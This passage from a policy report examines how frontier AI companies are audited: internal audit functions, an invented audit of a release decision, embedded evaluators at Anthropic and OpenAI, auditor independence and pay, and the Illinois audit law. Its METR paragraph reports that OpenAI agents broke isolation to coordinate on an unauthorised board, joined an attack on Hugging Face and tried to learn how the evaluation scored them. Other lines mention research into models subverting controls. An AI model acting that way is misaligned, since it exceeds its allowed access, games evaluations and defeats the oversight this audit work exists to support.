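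Schuett also thinks that internal audit would give directors better information. He cites the 2023 dispute in which OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, after directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett doesn't claim that an internal audit team would have changed the outcome. He also suggests that the team could receive reports from whistleblowers, though he admits this isn't its typical role. An engineer who feared retaliation could then reach the board without sending sensitive information outside the company.

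He concedes that internal audit causes friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months to that. Senior managers may also find informal ways to influence the auditors. And few people know both AI and internal auditing, so a company could set up the team and still get little from it.

Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these problems. His evidence comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That association may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. It also may not carry over to AI, since accountants have a much clearer idea of what a correct record looks like than anyone has of a safe model. His case is strongest for checking compliance with the company's own rules, because an auditor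 can find out whether a committee saw a test result without resolving open questions in AI research.

### Scope, staff, timing and information

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines the practical choices in setting up internal audit. The paper was written partly to help companies follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories are expected to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance.

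A company first has to decide what its auditors will examine. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and last longer, but a badly run company can pass them with good paperwork. Before its data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

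Audits of the surrounding system can catch failures that the other two kinds of audit miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. An auditor who tested only the filter would have learned how well it worked when it was on. To find the lapse, the auditor would have had to list every route people used to reach the models and check which filters ran on each.

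The company must also choose whether to staff internal audit with employees or an outside firm. Employees know the systems and can examine confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other companies, but needs time to learn how the company works. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists when necessary. The arrangement can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced the whole function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

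How often to audit something depends on how quickly it changes. IIA standards require the team to reassess the company's risks at least once a year, and Gomez and colleagues want AI developers to update the audit plan more often. They put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit of the latest model would miss about two releases in three. But auditing everything at every release would exhaust the auditors and the safety staff who have to answer their questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits of governance, more frequent audits where risks change fast, and automated monitoring of system controls. After an incident, an unscheduled review can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

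Finally, auditors need the right information. Gomez and colleagues distinguish structural information (such as organisation charts and board minutes), procedural information (written methods), operational information (interviews and incident records) and technical information (logs, test results and weights). An auditor who sees only structural and procedural information can confirm that a rule exists, but not that anyone follows it. The team can limit the security risk of sharing information by letting only its technical members see the most sensitive files. If the company still refuses access, the auditor should lower the assurance level and explain why.

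### One audit of a release decision

The following example is invented, though some of its checks come from Gomez and colleagues. A provider has published a rule: before it releases a model, the model's safeguards must block at least 99% of a standard set of requests for help with biological weapons, in the configuration that customers will use. If they block fewer, only the board can approve the release. The provider released a model in March, and its internal auditor starts work in April.

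She first breaks the rule into statements she can check against records: that the test took place before the release, that it covered the configuration customers received, that the safeguards reached 99%, that nobody ran the test repeatedly and kept the best score, and that the people who approved the release saw the result.

She then takes records directly from the systems that hold them, so the launch team can't choose what she sees. These records include the log of every test run, the signed approval, the minutes of the release meeting and the list of changes made after the test. The log shows a single run, in which the safeguards blocked 993 of 1,000 requests. She compares digital fingerprints (short codes that change if a file changes) and confirms that the tested weights are the ones that were released.

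The list of later changes has 240 entries. If 12 of them were improper, a random sample of 25 would have about a 26% chance of missing all 12. She therefore reads all nine changes that affected the safeguards and samples the rest. One of the nine, made four days after the test, loosened the filter on biology questions.

The internal auditor interviews three people separately. The engineer who changed the filter says that it had been blocking ordinary questions from biology students, and that he thought the rule covered only the model. The evaluator who ran the test didn't know about the change. The manager who chaired the release meeting saw a score of 99.3% with no note of the configuration tested. All three may be telling the truth, so the auditor looks for the control that should have caught the mistake.

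Next she re-runs the test in both configurations. With the old filter, the safeguards block 992 of 1,000 requests, so the test still works as it did before. With the released filter, they block 968. A true rate of 99% would produce about ten failures, and 32 is far too many to blame on chance if the requests are reasonably independent. Because customers are using the weaker filter, she tells the responsible executive and the chair of the audit committee that day. The company restores the old filter, and she writes up the finding:

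| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Rule | Safeguards must block 99% of test requests in the released configuration, unless the board approves an exception |
| What happened | The company released a configuration that blocked 96.8%, without asking the board |
| Cause | The release software does not tie a test result to a configuration |
| Consequence | For several weeks, customers used a product that failed the company's published rule |
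| Recommendation | Stop any release whose configuration differs from the tested one |
| Response | Management agrees; the head of release engineering will make the change by 30 June |

Managers may correct factual errors in the draft, but they can't change the rating. The full report goes to the audit committee, which can ask whether earlier releases had the same problem and whom the company should tell. The auditor has shown that the company broke its rule, but this doesn't establish whether the 99% threshold is safe enough. If she finds no evidence that anyone considered that question, she should tell the committee.

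On 30 June the head of release engineering reports that the change is complete. The auditor tries to push a mismatched configuration through a copy of the release software, and the software rejects it. She also checks the next real release before closing the finding.

### How internal audits fail

Shortly before a launch, managers may ask an auditor to postpone a test, narrow the scope or soften a rating. Dated drafts can reveal this. If a rating fell from high to medium, the file should show who requested the change and what new evidence justified it. METR set a good example in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. It explained the differences in an appendix and recommended that readers refer to the original.

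An auditor may also depend on the manager under audit, even if the organisation chart shows the auditor reporting to the board. Records of who appoints the auditor, approves the audit budget and decides the auditor's bonus can show whether this is the case. The audit committee's minutes should show regular meetings with the auditor without executives present. Comparing the auditor's proposed plan with the approved one may also reveal that a manager removed an awkward subject.

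The third common failure is to report a problem and not follow it up. A register of findings should keep the original deadline, every extension, the name of the person who approved it and the evidence for closing the finding. If staff overwrite old dates, a fix that is two years late can look as if it is due next month. Anthropic's public change log for its safety roadmap records that in May 2026 the company moved one research target from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into another goal. The delay may have been sensible, and readers can ask about it because the log still shows the old date.

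### Dividing the work with an external auditor

Internal and external auditors have different strengths, so a provider that has one still benefits from the other.

| | Internal audit | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Should have all records, systems and staff, within the company's own security | Has what the contract or the law provides |
| Speed | Can follow a decision as managers make it | Must first arrange access and learn how the company works |
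| Independence | Reports to the board, but relies on the company for pay and promotion | Belongs to another organisation, but may rely on the provider's fee |
| Audience | Board and managers | Board and executives, sometimes regulators, and the public in a shortened version |
| Legal exposure | Claims usually fall on the employer, and reports may become evidence against it | May owe damages itself to the client and possibly to others |

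Internal audit and outside reviewers can also waste each other's time. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which a board receives so many uncoordinated reports that it misses the gaps between them. IIA standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate with outside reviewers and consider relying on their work.

An external auditor needs to be cautious about relying on internal audit work. In financial auditing, the international standard ISA 610 lets external auditors use this work only after they have assessed the internal team's objectivity, competence and methods. They must also repeat some of the work, and they alone remain responsible for their opinion. The same approach would suit AI audits, especially if the external auditor may be liable for mistakes.

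In the invented example, an external auditor could use the internal auditor's map of the release process, her list of changes and her interview notes to decide where to look. The external auditor can check the list by extracting part of it again from the original system, and should independently confirm which configuration is live and re-run the test that supports the conclusion. The external auditor also needs fresh requests, since engineers may have tuned the filter to the company's standard set. Brundage and colleagues likewise want external auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, not just validate the company's.

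External auditors can reuse some material from earlier audits. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used non-public information from a previous review. This saves time, but the auditor has to confirm that the old information still describes the current models.

### What companies disclose

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide governance. Undated job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic show that both have internal audit teams, though OpenAI's is at an early stage.

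OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* describes a team building the internal audit function "from the ground up". The job covers model governance and human oversight as well as cybersecurity, so OpenAI intends its internal auditors to examine at least some AI risks. The person hired would also help with reporting to the board. A second advertisement, for an *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers finance, operations and compliance. Both jobs are listed under Finance, which doesn't settle whom the head of audit reports to. Both also offer equity, so the auditors would profit if a launch raised the company's value. Gomez and colleagues say that shielding in-house auditors from incentives tied to deployment helps protect their independence.

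The two Anthropic job advertisements concern financial reporting. The *Head of IT SOX* reports to a Head of Internal Audit and prepares the company for a stock-market listing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial controls. This person both designs and tests controls, so they could end up checking their own work. The *Head of Business Controls* leads the financial audit programme. Neither advertisement mentions auditing model safety, though others on the team may do it.

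Anthropic publishes rules that an internal auditor could test, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it expects to issue a Risk Report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomes the August edition because it revealed alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. He adds that his favourable view assumes Anthropic isn't silently omitting the worst. Outsiders can't easily check that assumption, but an internal auditor with full access could do so for the board.

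### When a finding becomes evidence

Suppose the invented provider had read the audit report and left the weaker filter in place, and someone had then used the model to cause harm. In an American lawsuit, the injured people could demand the report through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The report would show what the company knew about its safeguards and when, and who was supposed to fix them. That would make it much easier to prove the harm was foreseeable. In many states, a jury could also award punitive damages if it decided that the company had consciously ignored a known danger.

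American law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and material prepared because of expected litigation, from disclosure in court. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. A routine audit report serves a business purpose, so copying it to a lawyer usually doesn't protect it. Some courts have recognised a separate privilege for candid self-criticism, but most have rejected it or kept it narrow. Showing a protected report to an external auditor can end part of its protection, which gives the provider a reason to withhold what the auditor needs.

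Legislators may also ask about earlier warnings. After three security incidents involving Anthropic's models, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. An earlier audit finding about the same weakness would have been such a warning.

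All this gives people a reason to put less in writing. An auditor may call a broken rule an "opportunity for improvement", or mention the worst problem only by phone. A manager may send the audit through the legal department, where fewer engineers will see the result. Schuett expects staff to resist audits more strongly if they can be held personally liable for their mistakes. How much these pressures would weaken internal audit at an AI developer is unknown, but a board that reads only softened reports must again rely on what executives tell it.

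A provider that avoids putting findings in writing can still be sued for negligence, because courts also consider what a reasonable company would have discovered. A written finding that led to a prompt repair can help show that the provider took care. The most damaging document is a serious finding that managers read and left unresolved. If managers decide to accept a risk, the record should state who decided, on what evidence, and when they will review the decision.

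## Choosing, paying and admitting an external auditor

Providers of frontier models still largely decide who audits them, what the auditor sees and how much of the result is public. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give up some of that control by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The unusually detailed agreements that followed show where an external audit can gain or lose its independence.

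### From selection to publication

A provider that chooses its own auditor can pick one known for mild reports, or decline to invite back one that was harsh. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

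An auditor has less to fear from a provider if a regulator appoints it or draws its name at random from an approved list. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, as Reuters points out in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A provider that insists on choosing can at least give several groups equal access, as more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators requested in a 2026 open letter. A lenient group would then have to worry that another would contradict it.

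Transluce, a non-profit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but a provider could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Requiring written reasons for each rejection would make that harder.

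Both sides then need to check for conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the provider, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditor and provider. They would also separate auditing from consulting, because an auditor that helped design a safeguard would later judge its own work.

These rules are harder to follow in AI than in accounting. Accountants typically treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. A long waiting period would also exclude many of the few people who understand these systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors while someone else leads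 the audit.

The contract sets the audit's scope, the fee and the right to publish. The fee should be the same whatever the auditor concludes. Most providers negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, so they can offer better terms to a friendlier one. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. The AI Evaluator Forum, which a group of evaluators founded in December 2025, has published a standard, AEF-1, that covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and restrictions on publication. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI.

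A narrow scope can weaken an audit even if the fee is fair. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims and to add independence and expertise. If a provider hires an auditor only to confirm its claims, the auditor can't examine claims the provider avoided making. A better contract lets the auditor widen the inquiry when it finds evidence of problems outside the original scope. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods.

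Auditors often still have to negotiate access after the contract begins. Transluce can ask for more during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so OpenAI at least faces public scrutiny when it refuses. Private access to staff is just as important, because some employees will know about problems that appear in no document. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, so an engineer with a complaint would have to assume that managers will hear about it.

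The auditor needs enough time and a model that does not change during testing. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Some providers have updated the model halfway through testing, which invalidated the earlier results. Brundage and colleagues also want the test environment to prevent the provider from observing or influencing the tests.

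Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor who arrives just before the public launch is also too late to prevent harm from the company's own use of the model.

The provider should then have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, such as a misread log, because publishing them would be unfair to the provider and mislead everyone else. The safest procedure is for the provider to comment in writing by a fixed date, and for the auditor to keep the comments and its replies on file. Private, open-ended discussion of the draft gives managers a chance to bargain over the conclusions.

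OpenAI has added an unusual condition at this stage that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but also lets OpenAI hold back testimony that Apollo can't prove another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

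The final report should state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasons for them and any recommendations. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the lead auditor sign it personally, because a signature requirement has improved results in financial auditing. The full version should go to the board rather than stay with the managers whose work the auditor assessed. Transluce, for example, will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

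A provider has most to lose when an audit is published, so it is most likely to want control over publication. Some redactions are legitimate, since an audit may describe weaknesses that a thief could exploit. The auditor keeps its independence if the contract lists the permitted kinds of redaction in advance and lets the auditor say publicly when a redaction goes too far, but loses much of it if it needs permission to publish at all. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that the conflicting accounts of an audit commissioned by HireVue, which sells hiring software, show how a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it controls publication.

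### Who examines frontier models today

The profession is tiny. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that perhaps a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Their employers examine quite different things:

| Auditor or evaluator | What it examines | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Dangerous abilities, misaligned behaviour, company risk reports and incidents | Ranges from testing through an API to working inside the company | METR accepts no payment from developers for this work | METR, though developers can redact |
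| Apollo Research | Deception and attempts by models to subvert human control | At OpenAI, selected models, training data and approved staff | Groups of this kind usually combine donations with company fees | Apollo, though OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards, often before release | Pre-release models, with deeper access in some trials | Taxpayers | The institute, which publishes more than most public bodies |
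| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Dangerous abilities, often before release | Pre-release models, with deeper access in some trials | Taxpayers | The US government, which publishes little |
| Accounting firms | Ordinary security controls, such as who can log in and who approves changes | Company records and staff, but rarely the model's behaviour | The company | Usually the company, which shows the report to customers |

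The two public institutes test models under voluntary arrangements with developers. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which published a best-practice guide for third-party evaluators in July.

Unlike METR and Apollo, accounting firms have large staffs and long experience of collecting evidence and signing conclusions, but they have less expertise in evaluating models. Some leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors, but a standard security audit reveals little about whether a model will deceive its users. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms could hire specialist evaluators as subcontractors. In their plan the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit, which would also give an injured person an obvious party to sue.

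METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much an outsider can learn from non-public records. After OpenAI's agents attacked the platform in July 2026, METR studied how they had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, and much less to steal the answers.

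Nobody could have reached these findings by testing the public product. The conclusion about motive matters for prevention, because restricting access to the answers wouldn't stop agents from targeting the scoring system. But METR was investigating a known failure. Auditors usually have to find a problem before it causes damage, without knowing which of a company's many records to read.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

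Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that also calls for independent assessment.

Anthropic announced the first results on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover.

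Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. METR keeps the team separate from its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those researchers can't see the team's work. This is sensible because a researcher who helped Anthropic with a method might hesitate to criticise it.

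METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged documents or model architectures. Anthropic worries that the architectures could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Excluding privileged documents is a bigger problem, because managers may route damaging findings through the legal department.

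METR is also the only evaluator with this much access, the highest of three tiers Anthropic has created. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

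These terms are better than those Anthropic first wanted. Reuters reported a few days before the announcement that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), including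 failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of alignment. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about such models, but the board committee will receive its unredacted findings.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least like an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes its job as helping to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says that this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may make models safer, but to keep auditing separate from consulting, Goodfire shouldn't later audit the same training.

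Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own part, saying that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes other critics, including Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has already approved.

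By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its promise for one evaluator. OpenAI had admitted more organisations, but on terms well short of those its chief executive had described. Some of OpenAI's restrictions may prove harmless in practice, and Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public if any prove harmful.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. They work for the regulator and have legal powers to demand documents. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and a future management could decide not to renew it.

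### What happens when the audited company pays

The strongest evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

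The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the selected plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old rules, many of the reports were false, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. The plants they audited also reduced pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest cut relative to how much emissions vary between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

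Because the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new rules, the difference is unlikely to come from cleaner plants having hired better auditors. But the experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. This matters because many AI proposals would change only the payment. A guaranteed fee might remove an auditor's reason to please the client, but if nobody checks its work, the auditor might also have no reason to work hard.

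The repeat checks would be difficult to copy for AI, because a second auditor can't directly measure how dangerous a model is in the way that a second team can re-measure a chimney to find out whether the first was right. A second auditor can re-run a refusal test on the same version of a model, so a regulator could use repeat checks with much more confidence on narrow factual claims, such as whether a safeguard was switched on, than on an overall judgement of risk.

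Credit rating agencies are a larger but less clear example. Before 2008, banks combined mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, found in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Payment was probably not the only cause, since the agencies also relied on poor models of the housing market. But an agency that depended on banks for its fees had little reason to look for faults in those models.

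New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell, because the law gives employers substantial discretion to decide whether their software is covered.

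Readers may also learn little from the audits that did appear. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that an audit could satisfy the New York law without fully assessing bias. They also examined five audits of software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA, and judged that all five could count as compliant with the relevant standard. The people who wrote the standard had wanted laboratories to test the software, find where it failed and avoid using it in those conditions, but none of the five audits set such limits. The standard often required laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a subject, which they could do with little or no testing.

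Paying these auditors from a central pool would not have fixed such problems. An independent auditor will still produce a weak audit if the rules only require it to answer weak questions, or if the company can decide that the rules don't apply to it.

For AI, several people have nevertheless proposed pooled payment. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to contribute to a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing ten developers once a year would cost at least $10 million, which is very little for this industry.

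The difficult question is who would control the fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum start one, since it already brings the developers together. That would stop any single developer from punishing its auditor by withholding a fee. But if the Forum also chose the auditors, the developers would regain that power as a group. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and business customers as other possible sources of money. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, though only on harms their policies cover.

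METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees by taking no payment from the companies for their embedded work, but they still depend on those companies for the access it requires. Changing who pays therefore solves only part of the problem unless the auditor also has a secure right of access.

### Would a market of auditors put safety first?

Some reformers want the government to license private auditors and let them compete. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this in 2023, and Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, promotes another. Broadly, the government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license organisations to verify that models meet them. Developers could opt in, and would receive partial protection from liability if their models were certified. An organisation could lose its licence for certifying models that don't meet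 the government's standards.

Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors in this market would compete mostly on speed and price rather than thoroughness. Developers want certificates quickly and cheaply. An auditor that goes beyond the government's minimum takes more of its clients' time and money, so they will go to a rival that doesn't.

Scholl argues that licensing auditors would not prevent leniency, because the government had certified the credit rating agencies too. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for leniency came years later and were never large enough to threaten a firm's survival. Accounting firms haven't always faced severe penalties either. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000, according to Scholl. Arthur Andersen did lose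 its customers after the Enron scandal, but governments have since been reluctant to let another large accounting firm fail, because so few remain.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, defends licensed auditors by arguing that verification organisations could "insulate the facts" about safety from political decisions about what to do with them. Scholl doubts this, since solid evidence for the safety of vaccines hasn't kept them out of politics. Brundage and colleagues make a more practical case, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that having many auditors avoids giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. They want private firms to do most of the work under public supervision. Several co-authors work for organisations that could win this business, including METR and Apollo, which is a reason to scrutinise the argument but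 doesn't make it wrong.

Competition between private testers has worked elsewhere. Companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify electrical products because many buyers avoid uncertified ones. Scholl accepts that buyers often want strict checks, such as those on a building's fire safety. He thinks AI is different because much of the harm could fall on people other than the buyer. A company that uses a model to write software may care much more about whether the code works than about whether the model could help someone else make a weapon. A market of auditors is therefore likely to protect customers better than it protects third parties, for whom shared liability matters most.

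Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way around this problem, because its auditors could earn more by being accurate even though they couldn't choose their clients. A regulator could likewise give more work to AI auditors whose findings are confirmed by a repeat check, so that auditors would compete to satisfy the regulator.

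This would work for faults that turn up often enough to measure. It would do much less for rare disasters, because an auditor could miss the warning signs for years while every repeat check confirmed its routine findings. Any scheme that revokes licences only after bad outcomes has the same weakness.

### Public or private auditors

Stein and colleagues studied nine American audit systems, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and medical software, to see when governments conduct audits themselves. Public bodies were more involved when an audit scored high on four criteria. The right-hand column shows how these criteria apply to frontier AI.

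| Criterion | Favours a public auditor when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of information | A leak could damage national security or expose trade secrets | High for model weights and weapons tests, lower for many management records |
| Cost of verification | The auditor must intrude deeply to check a claim | High for studying a model's internals, low for standard tests through an API |
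| Uncertainty | Experts have no settled way to measure the risk | High for new abilities and effects on society, lower for ordinary computer security |
| Harm to third parties | A failure would hurt people who never dealt with the company | High for weapons and cyberattacks, lower for faults that affect only a customer |

Aviation scores high, and public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices in telecommunications score lower, and private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the public body supervises them.

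Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, which is why Stein and colleagues want public bodies to have a direct role in the most sensitive model tests. Private firms could do most audits of governance and security, as well as simpler tests through an API, under public supervision. This division is sensible because it reserves scarce public specialists for the work where a private auditor's mistake or leak would do most harm.

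The case studies describe what governments do but don't measure whether public audits find more faults. Aviation regulators may be heavily involved because this makes flying safer, or because crashes attract political attention. The four criteria can help a legislator decide where a public auditor is most needed, but don't prove that it would do a better job.

Public auditors can also miss important problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how its accuracy varied between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit outside researchers with getting it to do so in 2019. The agency then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. It had been independent of the software companies all along, but it hadn't looked for these differences.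 A public auditor therefore benefits from independent researchers with enough access to test what it has overlooked.

A public body that audits models also needs enough staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU, it might need hundreds of employees. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI, its American counterpart, had substantially fewer resources. The American government is therefore poorly equipped to take over the most sensitive audits, although most of the leading developers are in the United States.

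## Meeting the audit rules now in force or enacted

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and they have until 2028 to do so. California has set rules for auditors but does not require any developer to use one. The European Union requires providers to evaluate their own models and can also test those models itself. The White House has obtained a voluntary promise of internal and external audits. None of these measures creates a new legal claim against the auditor for people harmed after a faulty audit.

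### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

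From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the Act if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

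Every year the developer must also hire a third party to audit its compliance with these requirements. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports could appear well after January 2028.

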